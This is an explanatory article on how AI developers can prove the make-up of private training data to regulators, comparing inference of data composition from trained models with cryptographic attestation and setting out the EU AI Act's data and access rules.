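# Proving the make-up of private training data to a regulator: inference from the model versus cryptographic computation

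## What it means to prove the make-up of a training set without showing it

A machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the records used to train it, and regulators have begun to ask about those records as well as the model itself. Some of their questions are statistical, such as what share of the records came from women or from people with dark skin. Developers often cannot or will not hand over the records. Researchers in cryptography and machine learning have therefore developed procedures that let developers demonstrate such properties of the data without revealing the records.

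Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that reads hand X-rays. It trained the model on private scans, and a regulator will approve the product only if 40 to 60% of those scans came from women. The company says 48% did, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe it.

The company is the prover, which trained the model and makes a claim about its data. The regulator is the verifier, which checks the claim, though a hospital considering buying the model could also fill this role. The composition of the training set is the share of records with a given attribute value, here the share of women, or a similar aggregate such as an average. The regulator's target of 50% is the required value, and the range from 40 to 60% is the acceptance window. An attestation is the procedure by which the prover shows the verifier that the composition falls within this window. Much of this framework comes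 from *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of which appeared at the security conference ESORICS in 2024.

The window in the example is also theirs, from an experiment on hand X-rays. They originally widened it from an exact match because their tool had trouble telling 50% women from neighbouring percentages, not as a matter of policy. Their method works in steps of ten percentage points, so it would be little help to a regulator who insisted on 48 to 52%.

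### Why neither the data nor a signature will do

The company often can't settle the matter by giving the regulator the scans. Scans are health data, which privacy law tends to protect more strictly than other personal data, and the hospitals that supplied them may have forbidden the company to share them. The company may also not want to share them, since a good training set is expensive to assemble and a rival could use it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting conflict between the legal requirement that outsiders be able to audit AI systems and the developer's need to protect the confidential data and proprietary models that an audit exposes.

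Developers will go to court to avoid publishing even a high-level summary of their training data. California has required makers of generative AI to post such a summary since January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued before the law took effect, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused in March to halt the law. The company took that refusal to a federal appeals court on November 18, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A regulator who wanted the underlying records could expect stronger resistance.

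Revealing the data to the regulator would not be enough to prove the make-up of the training set because, as Duddu and colleagues point out, a dishonest prover could still manipulate the result. A regulator given a folder of scans could not tell whether the model was trained on those scans or on others.

A signed statement takes less work to provide, but it is weak evidence. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, had claimed to train on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. In April 2025 the FTC brought a similar complaint against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model's training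 suited it only to academic writing. Both cases led to consent orders, so these remain allegations. A signed statement has some value because a company that lies in one risks a penalty, but someone has to discover the lie first, and the statement alone gives its reader no way to check whether it is true.

### Two claims, not one

A cryptographic proof has to establish both that the dataset has the required property and that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Duddu and colleagues set out these requirements separately.

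It is easy to overlook how little the first is worth without the second. Suppose the company owns 10,000 scans, 2,000 of them from women, and trains its model on the lot. The true share is 20%. For the audit it makes up a smaller dataset from the same files, with all 2,000 of the women's scans and 2,000 of the men's. Any sound method, however strong its cryptography, will confirm that half of these 4,000 scans came from women. The confirmation is correct. It is also irrelevant, because the model on sale learned from a different collection. (The second claim is no use alone either: it would tell the regulator that the model came from a certain hidden dataset, and nothing about who is in it.)

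The second claim is also much harder to prove. Counting the women in a dataset takes one pass through one column, whereas training makes a long series of small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and a proof has to account for every adjustment. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the paper's own solution does not apply when nobody fully knows the data before training begins, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

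By September 2026 there was a faster method. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) judge that proving every training step cryptographically is usually too slow to be practical, and that statistical methods tend to miss extra data the trainer never declared. Their system records a short fingerprint of the model at every step and re-runs a random sample of the steps to check whether the results agree. Training a language model with two billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it. But the fast version gives a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof, because it relies on what they call an engineering assumption, namely that a dishonest trainer cannot forge or alter a piece of scrambled software running alongside its own training program.

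Estimating the composition from the trained model avoids the problem of a swapped dataset, because the regulator examines the model itself rather than scans the company has selected. However, the estimate may be wrong. Cryptographic methods give an exact count for a dataset, but proving that the model was trained on that dataset takes a lot of computation. Most of the trade-offs between the two approaches come from this difference.

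Fraudulent relabeling can defeat both claims at once. If the company relabels 3,000 of the men's scans as women's, its 10,000 scans pass the count at 50%, and the model really did learn from them. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), as in earlier work on such proofs, the guarantee holds only relative to the dataset the developer fixed in advance. Establishing that the dataset is authentic takes trusted data sources, outside authentication or further proofs.

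### Four requirements and two kinds of error

Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for an attestation method. It must preserve confidentiality, so that neither the verifier nor anyone else learns anything further about the training data. It must be effective, distinguishing compliant datasets from non-compliant ones with acceptably few mistakes. It must be robust, so that a prover cannot cheat to pass off a non-compliant model as compliant. It must also be efficient, requiring no more computation and data transfer than the parties can handle.

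Confidentiality here protects the training data but not the model. The company is assumed to let the regulator read the model's weights, since a company that wants approval has an incentive to cooperate. The regulator is assumed to be curious but to follow the agreed procedure. Both assumptions seem fair for a product that needs a licence, but less so for a developer that regards the weights as its most valuable secret. Robustness covers only wrong approvals, since no prover has a motive to make itself fail.

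A check's effectiveness is measured by two error rates. The false accept rate is the fraction of non-compliant models that pass, and the false reject rate is the fraction of compliant models that fail. Suppose 100 suppliers each seek approval for one model, and 60 of the models are compliant. If the check passes 4 of the 40 non-compliant models, its false accept rate is 10%. If it fails 15 of the 60 compliant models, its false reject rate is 25%. The regulator then approves 49 models, of which 4 (about 8%) are non-compliant.

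That last figure depends on how many of the applicants are compliant, so a low false accept rate doesn't guarantee that an approval is reliable. If the two error rates stay the same but only 20 of the 100 suppliers are compliant, the regulator approves 15 suppliers rightly and 8 wrongly, and more than a third of its approvals are mistakes.

Where a method produces a score, the verifier can move the pass mark to lower either the false accept rate or the false reject rate, but usually only by raising the other. Duddu and colleagues fix one rate at 5% and measure the other. Which rate to keep low depends on who should bear the mistakes. Patients bear the consequences of a false accept, while a false reject leaves an honest supplier to find another way to prove its case.

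### The tools

To estimate the composition of a training set from a model, a verifier usually trains other models, called shadow models, on data of known composition. For the hand X-rays, the regulator would gather its own scans, train many models on sets with 20% women, many more on sets with 30%, and so on, and then train a classifier to tell these groups of models apart. The technique was first developed as an attack, called property inference or distribution inference, in which an outsider learns something about private data that its owner did not mean to reveal.

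How much the verifier can learn depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, while white-box access also lets it read the weights.

Secret sharing belongs to the cryptographic route, which computes on hidden data. It splits a value into pieces that look random and reveal nothing on their own. Suppose the company wants to hide a 1, meaning that a patient is a woman, and adds modulo 100, so that 100 counts as zero. It draws 37 at random for one server and gives 64 to another. The pieces add up to 101, which leaves 1, but a server that sees only one of them can't tell whether the patient is a woman or a man. If each server adds up its pieces over all patients, the two totals combine into a count of women, and neither server has seen a patient's record. Two-party computation extends the idea to more complicated functions,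 including the training of a model. The data stay secret only if the two servers don't pool their pieces. The more efficient protocols also assume that the servers are semi-honest, which means that they follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see.

A commitment is a short value that the company computes from its dataset and publishes. Nobody can work out the data from it, and the company cannot later produce a different dataset that matches it, so any change to the data between checks can be detected.

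A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to the training of a widely used kind of decision-tree model, gives the standard three-part definition: an honest prover always convinces the verifier, a prover who convinces the verifier must actually possess data that make the statement true, and the exchange reveals only that such data exist. Combined with a commitment, such a proof can cover both of the claims above. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and then answers auditors' queries about what it committed to.

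A trusted execution environment relies on hardware instead of the mathematics used by the other methods. It is an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it ran on what data. In the system *Laminator* (2024), the hardware signs a property such as the gender ratio together with a hash of the dataset, a short string that identifies the dataset. The verifier can check the signature without seeing the data, but it must trust the chip and its maker.

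### A balanced dataset is not a fair model

The regulator in the example presumably cares about the share of women because it wants the model to work for women, and there is good evidence that the two are connected. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for 14 chest diseases on X-ray collections in which the share of women ranged from none to all. The classifiers performed worse on the under-represented sex, and a split of 25 to 75 was enough to produce a significant drop compared with balanced data. Classifiers trained on balanced data did about as well on men as those trained on men alone, and likewise for women.

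But the connection is loose. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, used the same two public collections but only one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the models did better on men in one collection whatever the share of women in training, even when every training image came from a woman. In the other collection the pattern reversed. The gap remained when the researchers cropped the breasts out of the images to test whether breast tissue caused it by obscuring the lungs. They attributed the gap mainly to factors specific to each dataset, not all of which they could identify, and found signs of frequent errors in the disease labels.

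Bad labels can make a model unfair even when its training data is perfectly balanced. If the labels for women are wrong more often, adding women also adds errors. According to *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, a clinic that uses biased labels to set the threshold for a positive result can also harm one group or all of them.

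For some groups, the mix of training data hardly affects a model's accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on eleven mixes, from 0 to 100% of a given group. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the further training included any. On images of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had been trained on none from that source. They propose that the mix matters to the extent that the model already represents the two groups differently.

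On this evidence, fairness does not always require an equitable distribution of training data, although Duddu and colleagues call it a prerequisite. Fairness is a property of a model's outputs, and to measure it the regulator has to run the X-ray model on test scans from women and men and compare the errors. This requires a well-chosen set of test patients with reliable labels, but no access to the training data. A supplier could prove that 50% of its training scans came from women and still fail this test.

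## The EU AI Act: what it asks of training data and what a regulator may see

Duddu and colleagues predicted that regulators would demand particular statistical properties of training data, and gave a draft of the European Union's AI Act as one of two examples. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and amended it in July 2026. The law now in force sets no required share for any group and lets regulators look at the data, both contrary to what the research on attestation assumes.

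The Act's data rules apply to developers of high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these systems by use, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices are among those products, so the hand X-ray model would normally count as high-risk.

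### No fixed share

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must act on any they find.

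The Act does not set a numerical range for the make-up of training data, such as the 40 to 60% window in the X-ray example. The right mix depends on the system's intended purpose, so an even split can be wrong. A model that reads mammograms could comply with almost no men in its training data. If three-quarters of the patients who will use a fracture-risk tool are women, 75% looks like a better target than 50%. Before a prover can attest that the data meets the requirement, someone, initially the developer, has to turn the Act's wording into a required value.

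Article 10 also lets developers meet these requirements through a combination of datasets. Suppose the X-ray company trained on 5,000 scans from one hospital, 20% of them from women, and 5,000 from another, 80% of them from women. Each set alone falls outside the window, but 50% of the combined scans are from women. The prover and verifier therefore have to agree on which records the count covers.

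A harmonised standard, a technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, could supply the missing detail. The law presumes that developers who follow such a standard comply. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI standards ready by the end of 2026. Two of the planned standards are relevant, one on the quality and governance of datasets and one on managing bias. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as still under development in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard that took effect on October 14 covers quality management systems instead.

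The drafts do not seem to name a method by which an outsider could verify a share. The abstract on DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page, from the German standards body, promises metrics and a methodology for assessing representativeness, which would help a developer measure its own data. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, outlined both drafts as convenor of the working group responsible for the data standard. The chapters of that standard cover governance, raw data, annotation, release, maintenance and use. In the bias standard, Davenport was still asking for help with the section on how to measure bias. (A separate standard on conformity assessment is also in draft.)

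### Permission to hold the labels

Calculating a group's share of the data requires knowing which records belong to the group. Ethnic origin is a special category of personal data, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. Sex is not a special category, but the X-rays themselves are, because they are health data. A developer who must look for discrimination may therefore lack permission to hold the information that would reveal it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict between non-discrimination and data protection law.

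The 2024 Act dealt with this in Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
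- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can reach the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of its retention period if that comes sooner.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

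Article 4a extends the same permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, but does not require them to look for bias.

The ban on access by other parties could be a problem for cryptographic attestation. In the version that Duddu and colleagues built, the prover secret-shares its data between two servers, which different companies can run. Article 4a does not settle whether sending the servers these random-looking pieces counts as transmitting the data, and a cautious lawyer might advise against sending them. A zero-knowledge proof looks safer, because the developer can compute it on its own machines and hand over only the proof.

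Standards are unlikely to resolve such questions soon. Davenport explained in 2025 that the working group was not standardising the old Article 10(5), partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement. The group also had little earlier work to draw on, and did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the Omnibus because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 10 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those under Annex I, including medical devices. Article 4a is already in force, so developers can start looking for bias before Article 10 requires it.

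Article 10 will not apply to many older systems. If the X-ray company puts its model on the EU market in July 2028 and never significantly changes the design, the model will be exempt no matter how skewed its training data is, and the company can keep selling new units of it. The main exception is for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

The rules for medical devices may also loosen. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can limit how Article 10 applies in those cases.

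### What the authorities may see

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police products on the market. Article 74(12) entitles them to "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data (European Commission, *Article 74*). The access must be relevant to their tasks and limited to what those tasks require. Authorities can access the material remotely, for instance through a programming interface, so they need not always take a copy.

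Before they can be sold, some products must also pass an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the purpose. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives notified bodies the same access to the data. If the data do not meet the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, already expected this access in its *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), along with independent datasets for additional testing where necessary.

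Duddu and colleagues assume that the developer hands over the model's weights and withholds the data. Annex VII reverses this order, giving a notified body access to the data first. The body can demand the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted every other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons. Market surveillance authorities must meet a similar condition before they can see source code. A developer may still volunteer its weights, but a notified body could hardly demand them to estimate a share that it could count in the data.

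The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, the Office's inspectors may enter business premises and copy data, and the Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to assist it.

Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The access power and the confidentiality duty already apply, but authorities will have little reason to use the access power on training data until the high-risk duties begin.

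A promise of confidentiality still protects patients less than not sharing their scans at all, because intruders could steal the scans from an authority that holds a copy, and deleting that copy afterwards would not help.

### What the public may see

Buyers and the public see far less than the authorities do. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content. The Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) calls for this summary to be broad rather than technically detailed. It should list the main data collections and describe the other sources, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. A reader might learn that a model was trained on a web crawl and a licensed photo archive, but not what share of the faces were women's.

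The Californian law that xAI is fighting in court is similar. It covers matters such as the datasets' sources, their size and whether they contain personal information, and requires no breakdown by group. Duddu and colleagues' other example, the US Algorithmic Accountability bill of 2022, addressed the make-up of data more directly. It would have made companies track how representative their data was and how they had measured this, but Congress never passed it.

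### Who still needs a proof that hides the data

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a conflict between audits and confidentiality. For regulators inside the EU, the law has largely settled it in favour of disclosure. If a French authority needs the X-ray company's scans to check compliance with Article 10, the company has no general right to send a zero-knowledge proof instead.

The company's best argument would come from Article 78. Once a proof has established the share of women, the company could claim that the scans are no longer strictly necessary. This might work if the authority wanted to know only that share. But Article 10 also covers errors, gaps and relevance, which the proof does not address.

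Even if the authority has full access, the company could show it a different dataset from the one used in training. A proof of training would help, but it need not hide anything from the authority. The company could supply the scans, the code and its training records, and the authority could repeat some or all of the training. That should take much less computation than proving the same thing cryptographically.

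Customers have a stronger case for needing hidden-data proofs than regulators do, because only authorities and notified bodies have access rights. A hospital choosing between two X-ray models could ask for the scans, but the company can hardly give patients' records to every prospective buyer. Buyers of non-biometric systems in Annex III are worse off still, because those systems do not currently go before a notified body. An employer buying hiring software, for example, has to rely on the developer's own assessment unless an authority happens to investigate.

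Outside auditors appointed by the AI Office assist an authority that can already obtain the data, while an auditor hired by the developer can usually sign a confidentiality agreement and inspect the data. Recital 67 of the Act, which explains the data rules, allows developers to rely on third parties that offer certified compliance services, including checks on the integrity of datasets. Such a firm could count the women in the training set and sign the result. A cryptographic proof is worth the extra computation only if the customer does not trust the firm, or if the developer is not allowed to show the firm the data.

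National equality bodies can obtain information and documentation kept under the Act, and since the Omnibus they request it through the market surveillance authority. It is unclear whether this includes the training data itself. They could obtain a proof filed with the technical documentation either way.

Regulators outside the EU have a stronger need for a proof. Article 78 allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, a Brazilian regulator would have to get the scans from the company, and EU data protection law restricts the export of health data. A proof of the share contains no patient records, so it should avoid both obstacles.

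In federated learning, the developer may not hold the training data. Several hospitals, for example, may train a shared model on their own servers and send the developer only the changes to the model's weights. Article 74 obliges developers to give regulators access to their datasets, but a developer cannot give access to records it does not hold. Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. A hospital that runs part of the training arguably supplies a service, so the agreement could require it to prove the make-up of its records without showing them to the developer or the other hospitals.

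Even data the developer once held may be incomplete by the time anyone checks. If the X-ray company recorded patients' ethnic origin only to look for bias, Article 4a requires it to delete those labels after correcting the bias. An authority that checks two years later may have full access to the scans but be unable to count the groups. The company could have prepared a proof of the groups' proportions while it had the labels. If it did not, the authority can still look for traces of those proportions in the trained model.

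## How much a trained classifier reveals about the mix of its data

A regulator who uses a trained model to estimate the share of women in its training data needs to know how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suri and Evans were the first to measure this systematically, in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), which a privacy journal published in 2022. They trained thousands of classifiers on data of known composition and tested how well an observer could recover that composition from the classifiers alone. The paper treats the observer as an intruder, but a regulator would do the same calculations.

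Ateniese, Felici and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They trained a classifier on other classifiers to find out, for example, whether a speech recogniser's training data included speakers with Indian accents. In *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (2018), Ganju, Wang and colleagues showed how such a classifier could take the weights of a neural network as input.

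### The guessing game

Suri and Evans define distribution inference as a game in which an observer has to say which of two candidate mixes a model's training data came from. For the hand X-rays, the mixes might be 50% women and 20% women. The trainer tosses a coin to choose one, draws a training set from it, trains a model and gives the model to the observer. The observer knows both candidate mixes and has other scans from the same general population, but doesn't see the coin toss or the training set.

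An observer who guesses blindly between the two mixes is right half the time. The observer's advantage is the probability of naming a mix when it is the true one, minus the probability of naming it when it is not. An observer who is right 75% of the time on each mix has an advantage of 0.5. If the 20% mix is non-compliant, that observer's false accept and false reject rates are both 25%.

The game concerns the mix the trainer draws from, not the exact records drawn, but the difference hardly matters for a training set of realistic size. If the trainer draws 3,600 scans from a mix that is 50% women, the share of women in the training set will typically be within one percentage point of 50%.

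A more serious limitation is that the regulator's task is harder than the game. The observer in the game knows that the true share is either 50% or 20%, but for a regulator it could also be 35% or 62%. Suri and Evans therefore also tested observers who estimate the share directly, without candidates to choose from.

### Three ways to guess

The loss test needs no shadow models. The observer builds one test set with 50% women and another with 20%, runs the model on both, and guesses that the training data had the same mix as the set on which the model is more accurate. The test goes wrong when one group is easier to classify. If men's scans are easier, almost every model will do better on the 20% set, whatever its training data.

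The threshold test corrects for this with 50 shadow models per mix. The observer finds which of the two test sets better separates the two groups of shadow models, and what accuracy on that set divides them. For example, if the shadow models from the balanced mix mostly score above 81% and the others mostly score below it, a target model that scores 84% counts as balanced. Like the loss test, this requires only black-box access.

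The third method is a classifier that reads weights, and so requires white-box access. Its main difficulty is that the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swap two of them, along with their connections, and the network computes exactly the same thing, although the list of weights now looks different. Ganju and colleagues' design applies one learned function to every neuron in a layer and adds up the results, since a sum is the same in any order. Suri and Evans extended it to convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with up to eight layers. It needs far more shadow models than the threshold test: they used 800 per mix. (Duddu and colleagues later turned this kind of classifier into a compliance check.)

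To estimate the share directly, they trained the weight-reading classifier to output a number instead of choosing between two possible shares. This required shadow models trained at shares ten percentage points apart.

### From accuracy to a number of records

An accuracy of 95% is unremarkable if the candidates are 50% and 100% women, and astonishing if they are 50% and 52%. To compare results across experiments, Suri and Evans convert each one into n, a number of records. The idea is that the model has revealed as much about the mix as n records drawn at random from the training distribution would have done. For two candidate shares the formula is

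n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(r)

where ω is the observer's accuracy. To find r, divide the smaller share of women by the larger, do the same for the shares of men, and take the larger result.

Suppose an observer can tell training data that is 50% women from data that is 20% women with 90% accuracy. The ratio of the women's shares is 20/50 = 0.4 and the ratio of the men's is 50/80 = 0.625, so r is the larger, 0.625, and n is about 2.2. A regulator would have to look at 16 of the company's scans to match that accuracy. The formula gives only a minimum because its proof assumes that every record supplies as much evidence as the most informative record could. The gap grows as the shares get closer. For 50% against 52% at 95% accuracy, the formula gives 42 records, while a real sample would need nearly 7,000.

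The formula for direct estimates has no such slack:

n = α(1 − α) / squared error

Here α is the true share. This formula rearranges the standard one for the error of an opinion poll, in which the share in a random sample of n records has an expected squared error of α(1 − α)/n.

Suri and Evans report an n of 8.8 for the share of women in US census data. At a true share of 50%, this implies a squared error of 0.25/8.8, or 0.028, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. For hand X-rays, n is 269, which implies a typical error of about 3 points. An estimate that is off by 17 points is of little use for checking whether a share is between 40% and 60%, but one that is off by 3 points would settle most cases.

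Both values of n are averages over many true shares, which makes weak methods look better than they are. An observer who ignored the model and always answered 50% would make no error when the true share was 50%, and a small one at 40% or 60%. Averaged over the shares from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%, that observer would score an n of about 8, so the census result of 8.8 is barely better than a blind guess. The X-ray result is much better than the same blind guess, which would score about 10 on that task.

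### Results by dataset

Suri and Evans tested each method on 1,000 models per mix. The observer and the trainer shared no records, and all training sets for a given task had the same size and proportion of each label, so only the mix differed.

These precautions greatly reduced accuracy. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy in telling census models trained on 38% women from those trained on 65%. Suri and Evans nearly reproduced that figure under the original conditions, where the two sides' data overlapped and the sizes and labels could vary with the mix. With the precautions, accuracy fell to 62%. The original classifier had apparently detected something other than the share of women. On a dataset of computer networks, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to at most 63% once the data no longer overlapped.

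The table gives their results for shares of people. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error over all the shares tested.

| Training data and task | Share inferred | Gap between shares needed for 75% accuracy | n for direct estimates | Typical error of direct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, high or low income | Women | 50 points | 8.8 | 23 points |
| Census records, high or low income | White people | 60 points | 6.0 | 30 points |
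| Celebrity photos, smiling or not | Women | 50 points | 10.6 | 17 points |
| Celebrity photos, man or woman | Young people | 60 points | 5.1 | 22 points |
| Hand X-rays, older or younger patient | Female patients | 20 points | 269 | 3 points |

Always guessing 50% would give a typical error of 32 points on the census and celebrity data. The estimates of the share of white people are therefore hardly better than that guess, and the estimates of the share of women in the census data are modestly better. On the X-rays, where the shares ran only from 20 to 80%, guessing 50% would be off by 20 points, while the estimates were off by 3. A gap of 30 points between two candidate shares of X-rays was always enough to tell them apart with at least 90% accuracy.

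Suri and Evans could not explain why the X-ray models reveal so much more than the census models. Sex is relevant to what both predict, since girls' bones mature earlier than boys', which matters when judging age from a hand, and sex is also related to income. A regulator therefore can't assume that a method proven on one kind of data will work on another, and would have to measure the error separately for each product.

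Composition can also mean an average, and in one case the classifier estimated this well too. For models that use a citation network to sort computer science papers by subject, it estimated the average number of links per paper with a typical error of about 0.6 links, on averages from 9 to 17.

The weight-reading classifier took the most computation, but the threshold test, which used a sixteenth as many shadow models, beat it in about 30% of the experiments.

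### Why extreme shares are easier to detect

On the census data, the weight-reading classifier was close to 100% accurate whenever one of the two candidate mixes was all men or all women, almost regardless of the other mix. It often did little better than chance when both mixes had middling shares of women and men.

Part of the reason is that random variation in a sample is greatest when a group makes up half of the data. With 22 records, an observer can tell a mix with no women from one with 10% women at 95% accuracy, because drawing even one woman rules out the first mix. Telling 50% from 60% at the same accuracy takes about 265 records, although the gap is just as wide.

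The other part is that a model trained only on men gets no information about how sex, one of the columns in the census data, relates to income. Adding even a few women changes this, while going from 50 to 60% women adds more of what the model already had. The effect was weaker for the celebrity photos, where accuracy at the extremes was far from perfect. Suri and Evans suggest that this is because sex and age are not inputs there, and the network may not represent them explicitly. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats testing whether a group is present at all as a special case of the game, with one of the two shares set to zero.

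This is unfortunate for regulators, who are more likely to ask whether a share is 50% or 35% than whether it is zero. Direct estimates had their smallest errors near 50%, but largely because the classifier producing them tends to give balanced answers. On the census data, its estimates usually fell between 20 and 60% women, whatever the true share. A regulator that accepts shares of 40 to 60% could therefore easily pass a model trained on data that was 80% women.

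### Better guesses from fewer shadow models

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger black-box method. It compares the target model with shadow models trained on each mix, using the probabilities the models give and not just their accuracy. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

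Suppose the company's model gives a 70% probability that a certain scan shows an older patient. A shadow model trained on the balanced mix gives 68%, and one trained on the 20% mix gives 60%. Their divergences from the company's model are about 0.001 and 0.023, so this scan favours the balanced mix. The observer averages the divergences over many scans, repeats the comparison for most pairs of shadow models, and chooses the mix with the most votes.

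With 50 shadow models per mix, this method distinguished training data that was 50% women from data that was 20% women with 90% accuracy on a newer set of census records, compared with 79% for the weight-reading classifier with 800. On celebrity photos it reached 90% against 58%, and on hospital records from Texas 89% against 50%, which is chance level. The weight-reading classifier was more accurate in some cases, such as the share of people with wavy hair, where it reached 92% and comparing answers reached 57%.

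Observers who can read a model's weights do worse than those who can only query it, which is odd because anyone with the weights can also run queries. Suri and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from so many weights. The poor results therefore show the limits of one method rather than of the information in the weights.

Five shadow models per mix were often enough for a useful guess. For the share of women in the census data, accuracy was 73% with five shadow models per mix, 83% with 50 and 90% with 400, averaged over nine or ten comparisons with a balanced mix. With 50 shadow models, accuracy was still 77% when the model returned only its final answer, without probabilities.

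How closely the shadow models resemble the target matters more. On the census data, average accuracy was 87% when they were similarly complex and 73% when they were not. A regulator can ask the company what kind of model it used, whereas an intruder has to guess.

All of these results are for two candidate shares. Suri and colleagues did not use the new method to estimate a share directly, leaving that to later work because of the computation involved.

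### Training methods that hide the mix

Researchers disagree about whom distribution inference threatens. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that it poses little risk to individuals because it reveals a fact about the whole dataset rather than any one person. The exception is a dataset about one or a few people, such as the health readings on somebody's phone. Ateniese and colleagues worried about trade secrets. A company could have the same worry about a regulator, who could use the same model weights to estimate proportions of the data that the company never agreed to disclose.

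The best-known protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. Ateniese and colleagues found that it did not hide the mix of the data. An observer could still tell whether a simple model of internet traffic had learned from visits to Google, although the observer's data overlapped with the trainer's. If differential privacy did hide the mix, inference would be useless to the regulator whenever a company used it to protect patients.

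Suri and colleagues repeated the test without overlap, on the share of women in the census data. With shadow models trained without noise, average accuracy fell from 83% to 69% at one privacy setting and 73% at a stricter one. When the shadow models were trained with the same noise as the target model, accuracy rose to 86% and 92%, so the protection had come mainly from the mismatch between noisy and ordinary models. This is expected, because differential privacy is designed to hide individuals while keeping aggregates accurate, and the share of women is an aggregate. However, the result comes from one dataset, and the method depends on the company stating its privacy settings truthfully.

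Resampling the data hid the original mix much better. A company with 8,000 men's scans and 2,000 women's could discard 6,000 of the men's before training, and the regulator would then correctly infer a balanced mix. But the company could instead include each woman's scan four times. In the census experiment, copying records in this way cut the observer's average accuracy to 52%, so a regulator would probably take such a model for a balanced one. Half of its training records would come from women, but from only 2,000 of them, so whoever sets the required value has to decide whether it applies to records or people.

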